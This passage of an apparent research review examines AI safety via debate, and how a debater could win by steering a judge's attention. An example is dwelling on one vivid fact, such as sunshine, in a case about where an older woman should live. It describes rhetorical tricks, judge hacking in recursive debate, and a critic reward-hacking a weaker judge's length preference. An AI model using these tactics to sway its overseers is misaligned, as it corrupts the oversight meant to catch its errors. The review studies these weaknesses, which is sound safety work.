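The honest opponent can object that rain, wind and ice are all weather. Kőszegi and Szeidl's model doesn't predict whether the judge will then treat them as one consideration again, so that question has to be tested empirically. Everyday vocabulary may limit how debaters can split or combine considerations, since people already have single words for climate and family. A debater would probably find it harder to present the doctor, the spare key and the short walk to the shops as one thing.

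Splitting the opponent's case into parts could also backfire. Listing parts made a restaurant voucher less attractive but raised jurors' awards. If the judge responds like the jurors, six separate mentions of the climate would strengthen the case for the coast. An honest debater who doesn't know how the judge will respond can't tell whether to bundle its own benefits or list them. It would learn which works by trial and error in training, but a dishonest debater would learn this just as quickly.

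### Why an accurate reply may still lose

Even a debater with a good list has to decide whether to address the weather. Saying that sunshine matters less than people think keeps the judge thinking about sunshine. Adding that the northern town also has fine summers invites the judge to compare the two climates further, and comparing regions seemed to raise the importance of climate in Schkade and Kahneman's study. In the trial experiments, too, attacking a request for damages may have been worse than ignoring it. But if the debater says nothing about the weather, the judge may think it has conceded the point.

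The focusing model allows a partial exception. If the opponent can show that the difference in climate is smaller than the judge believes, the judge also gives climate less weight, so reducing the gap from 3 to 2 reduces its contribution from 9 to 4. But this reply is honest only if the weather speech exaggerated the gap. If the speech was accurate, an honest opponent can only point to something else.

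The opposing debater then has to make the judge imagine many small things as clearly as one large one. A person can picture a warm January afternoon at once, but ten minor conveniences don't form a single picture, and some are valuable mainly because nobody notices them. The woman may not think about her neighbour's spare key for years, until she locks herself out. To be equally vivid, the opponent will be tempted to describe one dramatic event, such as a fall on the coast with nobody to help. That might restore the balance, but only by replacing the judge's exaggerated picture of the sun with an exaggerated picture of an accident.

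Turns in debate experiments are often too short for anything more thorough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited each debater to three turns of up to 100 words to keep human judges' attention. A debater who covered all ten benefits in one turn would have at most ten words for each.

Longer turns also cause problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also kept the critic from making sufficiently nuanced arguments, even when a fuller explanation might have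 helped the judge.

More rounds may not help either. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, on code and logic questions with AI judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals changed almost nothing. If this is also true of welfare questions, the debater arguing for family should put its whole case into its first reply rather than spread it over several rounds. But a single error can be enough to settle whether a program works, so the first message may have contained more of the argument there than it could in the woman's case.

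An honest debater may also have to exaggerate to win. Suppose the debater describes all ten benefits of staying separately and the judge applies the focusing model's weights. To beat the coast's 9, the debater has to make each benefit look worth about 0.95 when it is really worth 0.4. It could do this without saying anything false, by describing the daughter's cooking or the grandchildren's faces at the window at length. If the debater for the coast then makes the sunshine look worth 4, the sunshine's contribution rises to 16 and each benefit of staying has to look worth about 1.26.

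Both debaters would then be using the illusion, and the judge might still reach the right verdict. But the reward depends only on what the judge ends up believing, so training would reinforce exaggeration as well as accuracy. The usual scoring also doesn't reward a debater for admitting that its opponent has a point. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic's reward, before any penalties, was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. A critic that confirmed a correct solution and convinced the judge would earn almost nothing. Some of their prompts told the critic to be an honest broker, but the reward was the same.

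An opposing debater might be able to undo the effect if honest exaggeration is easier to sustain than dishonest exaggeration, perhaps because a debater with more real benefits has more to dwell on. But in the woman's case, this advantage would go to the side with ten small benefits, even when one large benefit on the other side outweighs them all.

### Steering the debate towards the judge's mistakes

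A debater chooses what to emphasise, and in many forms of debate also helps choose the question the judge answers. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones, pick one to disagree about, and repeat until they reach something the judge can decide directly. A debate about whether the woman should move could become one about whether she would be lonely, then whether she would make friends in her first year, and finally how often the coastal town's walking group meets.

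Debate appeals to its supporters because an argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step, provided that the reasoning connecting the steps is sound. An honest critic can break that step down to a question simple enough for the judge to answer correctly, so the judge never has to understand the whole argument. But the verdict then depends on the judge's answer to that one question, and a dishonest debater wins if it can arrange for the question to be one the judge gets wrong.

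If each question splits into five and the debaters do this four times, the debate can end at any of 5⁴ = 625 small questions. A judge who is right 99% of the time will get about six of them wrong, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance that there are none is about 0.2%. The judge would almost always be right on a question picked at random, but a critic who is attacking a true conclusion and can choose the path needs to find only one that the judge gets wrong.

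That calculation assumes that the honest debater can't avoid the judge's weak spots. In many versions of debate, the honest debater has some control over this, because the defender of the conclusion decides how to divide it into parts and the critic decides which part to challenge. An honest defender who knows that the judge overvalues sunshine could look for an argument that doesn't require the judge to rule on sunshine. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* turns this idea into a protocol that requires arguments to hold even if a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. A dishonest defender has a harder task than a dishonest critic, because it has to place its false step where the judge will approve it even after an honest opponent has pointed it out.

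Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this problem judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that the judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also argue that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case over "adversarially reachable claims", meaning the claims a debater trying to win could put to the judge. Most debate experiments measure something closer to average accuracy, because the experimenters choose the question and assign the answers.

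Debaters can find these claims through training, without a theory of human psychology. If the side with the better climate wins more often when debates end in a comparison of climates, training will make such endings more common. Systematic errors are easier to exploit than random ones, because a tactic that works on one question will also work on similar ones. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement and limited attention among the main weaknesses of human supervision, and the focusing illusion involves both.

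The debaters can break the woman's choice into many factual questions, about bus routes, hours of sun or how often her daughter visits, and a judge with access to records could answer nearly all of them correctly. But deciding what is best for her also requires judging whether the sunshine is worth more to her than the lunches. Breaking that comparison into smaller ones doesn't remove the problem, because each still asks how much one thing matters beside another. A dishonest debater can therefore concede every fact about her family and make the whole debate depend on the comparison, where the focusing illusion would affect the judge.

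## Experiments with people judging AI debates and AI advice

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's weaknesses only if those weaknesses persist when an opponent argues back. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them. Other recent experiments have found that debate helps people reach the right answer. Both findings can be true, because an experiment can show that debate helps judges without measuring how much debaters gain from tricks. None of the experiments included questions about anybody's welfare.

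### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with known solutions, including one about a stolen diamond necklace and one about a missing school quarterback. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of a mystery website had tended to blame that person. The judges read six speeches instead of the story. Each debater retold the case, accused its suspect and then rebutted the other side. A plan written in advance set which facts each speech used, and the debaters could not invent any.

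Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, which makes 68 debates in all. In an altered version, one debater's accusation and rebuttal used one of four kinds of rhetoric:

- Anchoring: the debater kept returning to one fact from the opening and treated it as the point that everything else had to outweigh.
- Verbosity: the debater added a further reason, with facts to support it.
- Jargon: the debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
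- Fallacies: the debater relied on a faulty form of argument, such as a false dilemma.

The debater accusing the culprit used the rhetoric in half of the altered versions and the other debater used it in the rest, so the experiment could separate being persuasive from being right. Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

People sided with the first speaker in 66.9% of debates when that speaker used the rhetoric, and in 49.7% when the second speaker did. The shift of 8.6 points is half that difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so some effect is very likely but its size is uncertain. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only about 75 people judged each kind, and none of the effects was statistically significant on its own.

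Of the four speeches, the anchoring speech is the most similar to the weather speech, despite its name. It kept the judge's attention on one true fact, just as the debater for the coast keeps talking about sunshine. The estimated shift was 9.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 20.4, so the experiment doesn't establish whether this tactic works.

The verbosity result is harder to count as a bias than the jargon result, because the jargon added no evidence. A debater who adds a relevant reason gives the judge more evidence, and a sensible judge should move somewhat toward that debater's side.

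The measured effect of rhetoric also depended on which speaker used it. In the plain debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker. Giving the rhetoric to the first speaker did not increase this figure, while giving it to the second speaker reduced it by 21 points. In the statistical model, rhetoric helps both speakers equally, which leads to an estimate of 61% for the plain debates. Only 72 people judged those debates, so 70.8% may be too high by chance. If it is accurate, the rhetoric helped only the second speaker.

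More important for the weather speech, the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues kept the other debater's speeches the same in the plain and altered versions, so nobody told the judge that the jargon added nothing or that the dilemma was false. The experiment shows that an opponent who argues its own case is not enough to protect the judge, but it doesn't test an opponent who points out the rhetorical tricks.

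### Screening the debates on AI judges

Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six AI models. They kept a debate if at least one model changed its verdict towards the debater using the rhetoric and no model changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version and tried again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. Unscreened rhetoric would presumably have a smaller effect.

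This matters less for estimating what trained debaters could do, because training also selects whatever wins. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a debater would also train mostly against an AI judge. The screening was crude compared with training, since it required only one model out of six to change its answer once, whereas a debater in training could try thousands of variations. The 8.6 points may be too high an estimate for ordinary rhetoric and too low for a trained debater.

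The screening could also have favoured better arguments. Each new version reworded the debater's accusation and rebuttal, and one version might have persuaded a model by explaining a clue more clearly. Some of the shift among human judges would then be a reasonable response to the clearer explanation.

### Speaking order, suspicion and physical clues

Judges were right in 63% of debates when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier to solve. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had its debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker.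 So it isn't clear whether speaking first would help the debater for the coast.

After giving their verdicts, participants in the detective study said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but because they answered this question after deciding, it is also possible that people who have just rejected a debater's case are readier to call it biased. People were poor at telling when rhetoric was present. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Familiarity with the kind of rhetoric used made no difference to how often people followed it.

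The 88 were about as accurate as the others, judging correctly 52% of the time compared with 51%. This is not very surprising, because the rhetoric supported the truth in half of the debates, and a judge who distrusts every debater who uses jargon will sometimes reject one who is right.

Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 people. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests judges do better if someone directs them to the right kind of evidence.

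Most of the difference comes from the necklace story. The hostess had left her necklace on a bed, and the thief's high heels had marked the carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Judges of this story who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, and the others 25%. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence were less accurate than the others (63% against 76%). In the remaining two stories, which were the hardest, only three judges relied on physical evidence. So judges did better by relying on physical evidence in a story where the best clue happened to be physical.

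The colonel's pockets are a small example of how a focusing attack might work. They are real and easy to picture, and give the judge something to think about other than the carpet. Of the 13 people who decided this story mainly on who had the opportunity to steal the necklace, two were right. The weather could have the same effect in the debate about the woman if it kept the judge from thinking about who would visit her.

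### Does an opponent improve people's answers?

The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and others then found that judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were human. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and others reported that people judging AI debates reached up to 88% accuracy. In the last two experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so debate had an obvious way to help.

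Two more recent studies measured people's beliefs before and after. The first was on unfamiliar science, and its debaters had no such private text.

| Topic and condition | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

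The science results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*. Participants judged claims about ten developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and artificial organs. A participant might start out believing that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, then read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest after some research. After a debate, 21% of people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% changed from right to wrong. After a consultancy, 20% changed to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one.

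Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it rose after a debate. So someone who had heard only the weather speech might be more confident about the woman's future than someone who had heard both sides, even though they had less reason to be.

The comparison between the two conditions is weaker evidence than the improvement within the debate group. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its members may have been wrong at first by bad luck. With groups of 92 and 80, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Many people were also still wrong after the debate. Among those who started with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20% to 44%.

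*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a topic on which people already had strong opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The AI debaters had scientific sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy.

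Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure could be due to chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. In the mainstream group, consultancy lowered accuracy by seven and a half points, so about half of debate's advantage there came from avoiding the harm done by a lone adviser.

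In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of them. If people resist misleading emphasis no better than they resist false claims, a lone adviser who talked only about the weather could often change the mind of a judge who initially thought the woman should stay.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI models to classify how the debaters argued. Conflicting evidence was the most common strategy, appearing in about two-thirds of debates. The debaters seldom told stories or appealed to empathy, as one would expect when they had scientific papers to cite. A debate about where an older woman should live would probably contain fewer citations and more vivid scenes, such as a description of a January afternoon. The judges in this study saw little of that kind of argument, so there is little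 evidence of how they would handle it.

### Advice from an AI that is usually right

A consultant in these experiments argues for a false answer about half the time, but an AI adviser that people use every day is right much more often, and its users know this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when people check the answers of such an adviser.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban after talking to a chatbot. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a very short debate. Those who read the arguments got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, a difference that could be chance. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so adding a person did not improve accuracy.

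But reading both arguments made people less deferential to the chatbot. Talking to it multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were also more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this accuracy comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds, hearing the other side helps most when the adviser is wrong, and the benefit is hard to see in average accuracy when the adviser is usually right.

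The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right. After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it.

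Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but they did no better than those without it (73% correct versus 74%). Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess GPT-4's suggestions for the problems it had got wrong. The experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The list was not meant to mislead anyone, but it sent people to check things that mostly would not reveal GPT-4's mistake.

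A social worker checking an AI's advice about the woman could make the same error. The worker might confirm the hours of sunshine, the price of the flat and the distance to the doctor, and grow more confident with each correct fact, even though none of those checks would show that the advice had left out the grandchildren.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that they knew of no public test in which people using an oversight method had done better than people who only heard a leading model argue for its preferred answer. They also reanalyse an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. One explanation is that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted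 the chatbot's, which would improve scores without anyone catching an error. Judges seldom already know the answer to a question about a stranger's future.

### Groups of judges

A jury might reduce the effect of one person's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested this by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the largest improvements in the study, although the groups were formed only in the analysis and their members never met.

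Discussing a debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In another condition, two to four people read a debate and then talked about it online for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When one person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Voting helped about as much as simple arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

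*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

Debate improved the accuracy of the individual judges in these groups by about 13 percentage points. A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when *p*, the chance that a single judge is right, is below one half, and more accurate when *p* is above one half. If debate raised *p* from 0.45 to 0.58, for example, the majority's accuracy would rise from about 43% to about 62%, very close to the real figures.

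This makes voting a poor defence against an illusion that most people share. If the weather speech misleads 60% of judges, *p* is 0.4, and a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than one judge. If the same vivid description misled them all in the same way, their mistakes would also be correlated, and adding judges would change little.

Confidence is an uncertain guide to whose vote should count most. In the science debates, people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the debater using the rhetoric. The two studies differed in many ways, but weighting votes by confidence could give extra influence to the people most impressed by a speech.

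### How debate can help and still reward manipulation

The studies that favour debate compare people's answers before and after a debate, or compare debate with consultancy. Liu and colleagues instead compared debates with each other. They did not ask people for a verdict before the debate and had no consultancy condition, so their results cannot show whether debate helped.

Their data also show why average accuracy is a poor measure of manipulation. Judges were right between 51% and 52% of the time in both the plain and the altered debates, because the rhetoric had supported the truth as often as falsehood and its effects on accuracy cancelled out.

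Suppose that the honest debater wins 60% of plain debates (an invented figure) and that a trick gives whoever uses it an extra 8.6 points.

| | Dishonest debater argues plainly | Dishonest debater uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater argues plainly | Honest side wins 60% | Honest side wins 51.4% |
| Honest debater uses the trick | Honest side wins 68.6% | Honest side wins 60% |

Each debater does better by using the trick, whether or not the other uses it. Once both use it, the honest side again wins 60% of the time, so an accuracy test would give the same result as before. Debate would still be better than guessing, even though debaters had an incentive to use the trick from the start.

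The last cell of the table is based on the assumption that tricks cancel out when both debaters use one. Nobody has checked this, because Liu and colleagues never let both debaters do so. Any debater can use jargon, so its effects may well cancel out. But only a debater whose side has something as vivid as sunshine can give the weather speech, so an opponent with ten small benefits to offer may be unable to copy it.

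### A direct test of the weather speech

Nobody appears to have run a debate experiment in which judges assess how well people's lives are going and the debaters' choice of topics varies. One obstacle is that researchers need a right answer to score the judge against. Life satisfaction surveys partly solve this problem because they record what large groups of people said about their own lives. The design proposed below uses these surveys.

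Judges would predict the average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, reported by two groups whose survey answers researchers already have. One group might be people over 65 who moved to a sunnier region at least two years ago, and the other people of the same age who stayed near their children. People who move differ from people who stay, so the figures could not show whether moving made anyone happier, but they could still be used to check the judges' predictions.

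Two debaters would argue about which group was more satisfied. Before they began, every judge would read the same page of facts about both groups, covering eight aspects of life such as weather, health, money and contact with family. Because the judges would already have the facts, a speech about the weather, for example, could change their minds by drawing their attention to it, but not by teaching them something new.

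The experimenters would then vary whether one debater spends its 150 words on the aspect where its group did best (a narrow speech) or on all eight aspects (a broad speech). They would also vary whether the opponent is absent, replies about the same aspect, or describes the rest of the two groups' lives. As in the detective study, the debater giving the narrow speech would be right half the time.

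The size of the focusing effect would be

*F* = *G*(narrow) − *G*(broad)

where *G* is the average lead that judges predict for the speaker's group. Suppose that the people who moved actually reported 0.1 points less satisfaction than those who stayed. After a broad speech, judges predict that the movers lead by 0.1, and after a narrow one by 0.6. *F* is then 0.5, and the narrow speech has taken the judges further from the truth. If *F* falls to 0.05 when the opponent describes the rest of people's lives, that reply has removed most of the effect. If it stays near 0.5, the attack works even against a sensible opponent.

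Some questions should concern things that do make a large and lasting difference, such as a severe disability. Otherwise a judge could score well by assuming that whatever the debaters emphasise is unimportant. The experiments could also compare a speech that describes only the coast with one that contrasts it with the grey town, since Schkade and Kahneman's results suggest that drawing a contrast matters more than just mentioning a feature.

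The hardest part would be recruiting enough people. The error in the California study was about 0.3 of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the experiment would need about 175 judges for each kind of speech. Testing whether an opponent halves the effect would take about 1,400 judges in each of four groups (narrow or broad speech, with or without the opponent), or fewer if each judge answered several questions. A study could therefore be large enough to show that the narrow speech works on people but too small to show whether debate protects them from it.

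## AI judges, and what debaters learn by training against them

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, an AI model judges most of the training debates, so the weather speech would usually have to persuade a model. An AI judge can consider every fact about the woman's life at once, so it may be less likely than a person to overlook the doctor or the spare key. But it learned about people's lives mostly from what people write, and people write far more about some parts of life than about others. Nobody appears to have tested AI judges directly for a focusing illusion, although several experiments come close.

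### How AI models weigh the parts of a life

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four AI models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their survey profiles. They compared how much each characteristic counted in the predictions with how much it counted in people's own answers. All four models exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction. Three exaggerated the benefit of education, which adds little among people with the same income, job and marital status. All four gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives.

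Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models follow public discussion, which often treats education as a mark of success and unemployment as a disaster. This would closely resemble the focusing illusion, with the amount written about a subject playing the role of a person's attention. The comparison suggests that an AI judge may start with the wrong weights. It doesn't show that a debater could change them by dwelling on one fact, because each profile listed all the facts in the same plain way.

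A second experiment tested whether new text could change the models' predictions. The researchers gave the models invented research papers that linked imaginary circumstances, such as having a dinosaur companion, to higher or lower life satisfaction. Three of the models adjusted their predictions to match the papers, even for similar circumstances that the papers had not mentioned. Reversing the papers' findings reversed the effect. The predictions of the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved in the same direction, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A debater who cites research on sunshine and happiness might therefore change how much an AI judge thinks sunshine matters. The effect would probably be smaller than for dinosaur companions, because the models had no other evidence about those.

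Newer models make a different error about income. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six of them and 93,901 people. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.217 more points of life satisfaction in the survey and 0.239 to 0.284 more in the models' predictions, so the models exaggerated the difference by 10–31%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, which was adjusted for health, work and other circumstances, because this one was not.

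Powdthavee also took 2,000 of the profiles and changed only the line about income. Claude Sonnet 5's prediction rose by 0.154 points per step, or about 1.4 points from the bottom of the income scale to the top. A single line in a long profile can therefore change the prediction a lot, but nobody knows whether it changes it too much, because no survey can observe the same person at ten incomes with everything else unchanged. To test for a focusing illusion, an experimenter would have to keep the income the same and describe it at greater length.

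The six models' predictions also varied 24–60% less than people's real answers did. An AI judge may therefore predict a typical older woman's answers reasonably well but do badly with an unusual one, such as a woman who would be relieved to live further from her children.

On questions of value, a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models answered 18 dilemmas that had no right answer, first in Korean and then in English. The probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 on average, and each model reversed its preference on two to six of the dilemmas.

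### Comparisons and conspicuous details

People who imagined selling a book of poems gave different ratings when they saw all the sales figures together and when they saw only one. AI models show a more extreme version of this pattern. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They described the ratings with a curve of the form

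rating = *β* · *x*^*ρ*

where *x* is the amount of money, *β* sets the overall strength of the feeling and *ρ* determines how much larger amounts add. If *ρ* is 1, winning twice as much feels twice as good. When nine models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, *ρ* was between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of these models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, it rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. With *ρ* at 0.2, a model rates winning £10 about 1.6 times as highly as winning £1. With *ρ* at 0.98, it rates winning £10 about 9.5 times as highly.

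The models were rating their own supposed feelings about small sums, which is quite different from predicting a stranger's life. But if the pattern carries over, an AI judge that compares a town with 300 sunny days to one with 250 will give the difference more weight than if it judged each town separately. Another concern about side-by-side judging comes from *The Comparative Trap* (2024), which reports that AI evaluators paid more attention to superficial qualities when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately.

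Developers often rank AI models by having an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), changing the reference model affected how well the results agreed with human judgments as much as changing the judge did, and often more.

Adding an option doesn't always have the effect the salience model predicts. In that model, an inferior option makes a similar one look better. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the opposite for Jev, an AI model that picks from a list of options. When the experimenters added an option similar to the wrong answer, the wrong answer lost support, apparently because the two similar options split it. Most kinds of added option changed Jev's first choice on 5–6% of questions, but on 14–16% of the closely contested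 ones. Much of the testing used messages from bank customers, so the result may not hold for towns.

Conspicuous details can also lead models to overlook something essential. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on questions with a built-in trap. In the title question, the car wash is close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the traps 54.8% of the time, and most of the others scored well under 30%. Models that were better at reasoning generally did better, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. But two of the models rarely noticed the problem, and when they did, they went along with the question anyway more than 80% of the time. So even if an opponent gets the judge to notice what the weather speech leaves out, the verdict may not change.

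These traps are easier to expose than the weather speech, because the missing fact settles the question, as the passport did in the holiday debate. Shopping is a closer comparison, since a buyer has to weigh several advantages. In an experiment from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models repeatedly chose one of three products. The highest customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 74–98 percentage points, and the lowest price raised it by 42–57. Customer ratings are worth considering, but an effect of 98 points means other features have little influence on the choice. A judge who treated welfare the same way would pick the town that was best on whichever aspect looked most important and hardly consider the rest.

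### Length, order and tone

Researchers have studied other biases of AI judges much more thoroughly. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases known from human psychology and found behaviour consistent with them in 17.8–57.3% of cases. Larger models and more specific prompts reduced the rate.

The best-known bias of AI judges was favouring an answer because of its place in the order. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared from the language models of 2026. But all five of the 2026 models tested still preferred longer answers, and an emotional tone or an appeal to authority could still change their verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that AI judges that assess images as well as text were also more vulnerable to length than to order. The preference for length can be stronger in some developers' models than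 in others, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a correction designed for one model may not work on another.

In the woman's case, a judge's preference for longer arguments might help the debater arguing for family, who has more benefits to describe. Tone is more likely to help the side with more vivid material.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, differences between passages accounted for 90% of the variation in how often a change of tone reversed the language models' verdicts. Some rewritten passages changed nearly every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. A debater in training would only need to find the passages that sway nearly every judge, and adding more AI judges would offer little protection.

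### What happens when AI models judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that human judges became more accurate after a debate, but it reports no general improvement for AI judges. After debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. If debate made no difference, a change at least as large as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as large as Claude Sonnet 4's about 7%. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, particularly because the researchers tested many models and settings.

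Both models were already right about 85% of the time before the debate, roughly twice as often as the human judges, so a debate had far more chances to make them wrong than to correct them. Combining the verdicts of three to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Elasky and colleagues explain more specifically why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In the three pairings of debater and judge where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. These judges endorsed 7–10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in a consultancy. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where judges became much less likely to check a solution for themselves once a critic had commented on it.

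A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that the judge must be above some threshold of capability, as Irving and Askell had suspected. The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were so few pairings. Neither condition would be easy to meet on a welfare question. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study, a simple statistical model with access to survey answers predicted life satisfaction better than any of the AI models, so a more capable debater may know little more than the judge about how much sunshine matters. The judge would also have no way to check the debater's claims.

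Letting AI judges discuss a case among themselves may make them less accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that had to say whether a solution was right and could see the correct answer. Having three of them criticise each other's verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. Telling the best judges to adopt a distorting persona, such as a very lenient one, changed their accuracy by at most 0.55%. Instant verdicts were often better on maths, but on a test of common sense, reasoning first raised one small model's accuracy from 71% to 95%. If judging a life is more like common sense than like maths, an AI judge should probably reason before it gives a verdict.

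### When an AI briefs a human judge

A person could instead make the decision using a briefing prepared by an AI, but the AI would have to choose what to leave out. Suppose a social worker has a long file on the man with dementia who might move to a care home, and asks an AI for a one-page summary. If the AI weighs lives as Pataranutaporn and colleagues' models did, the summary will probably say a lot about his diagnosis and little about how much he likes to decide when he gets up and what he eats. Everything in the summary could be true, with no intent to mislead, but it would still make his illness the focal aspect before the social worker started to think about the decision.

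A critique can do the same. In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic that could find no mistake in a solution was instructed to show the judge which part most needed attention, instead of saying that the solution was correct. This is sensible for maths, where looking harder at a correct step does no harm. But in a welfare judgment, looking harder at one part of a life may be enough to make that part seem more important. A critic that asks the judge to consider the woman's winters very carefully could lead the judge to favour the coast without arguing for it.

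The questions that GPT-4 gave Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also steered what the freelancers checked. None of these studies measured whether an AI briefing changes how much weight a person gives to each part of a life. A study could test this fairly easily by giving people the same file with different summaries.

### What debaters learn in training

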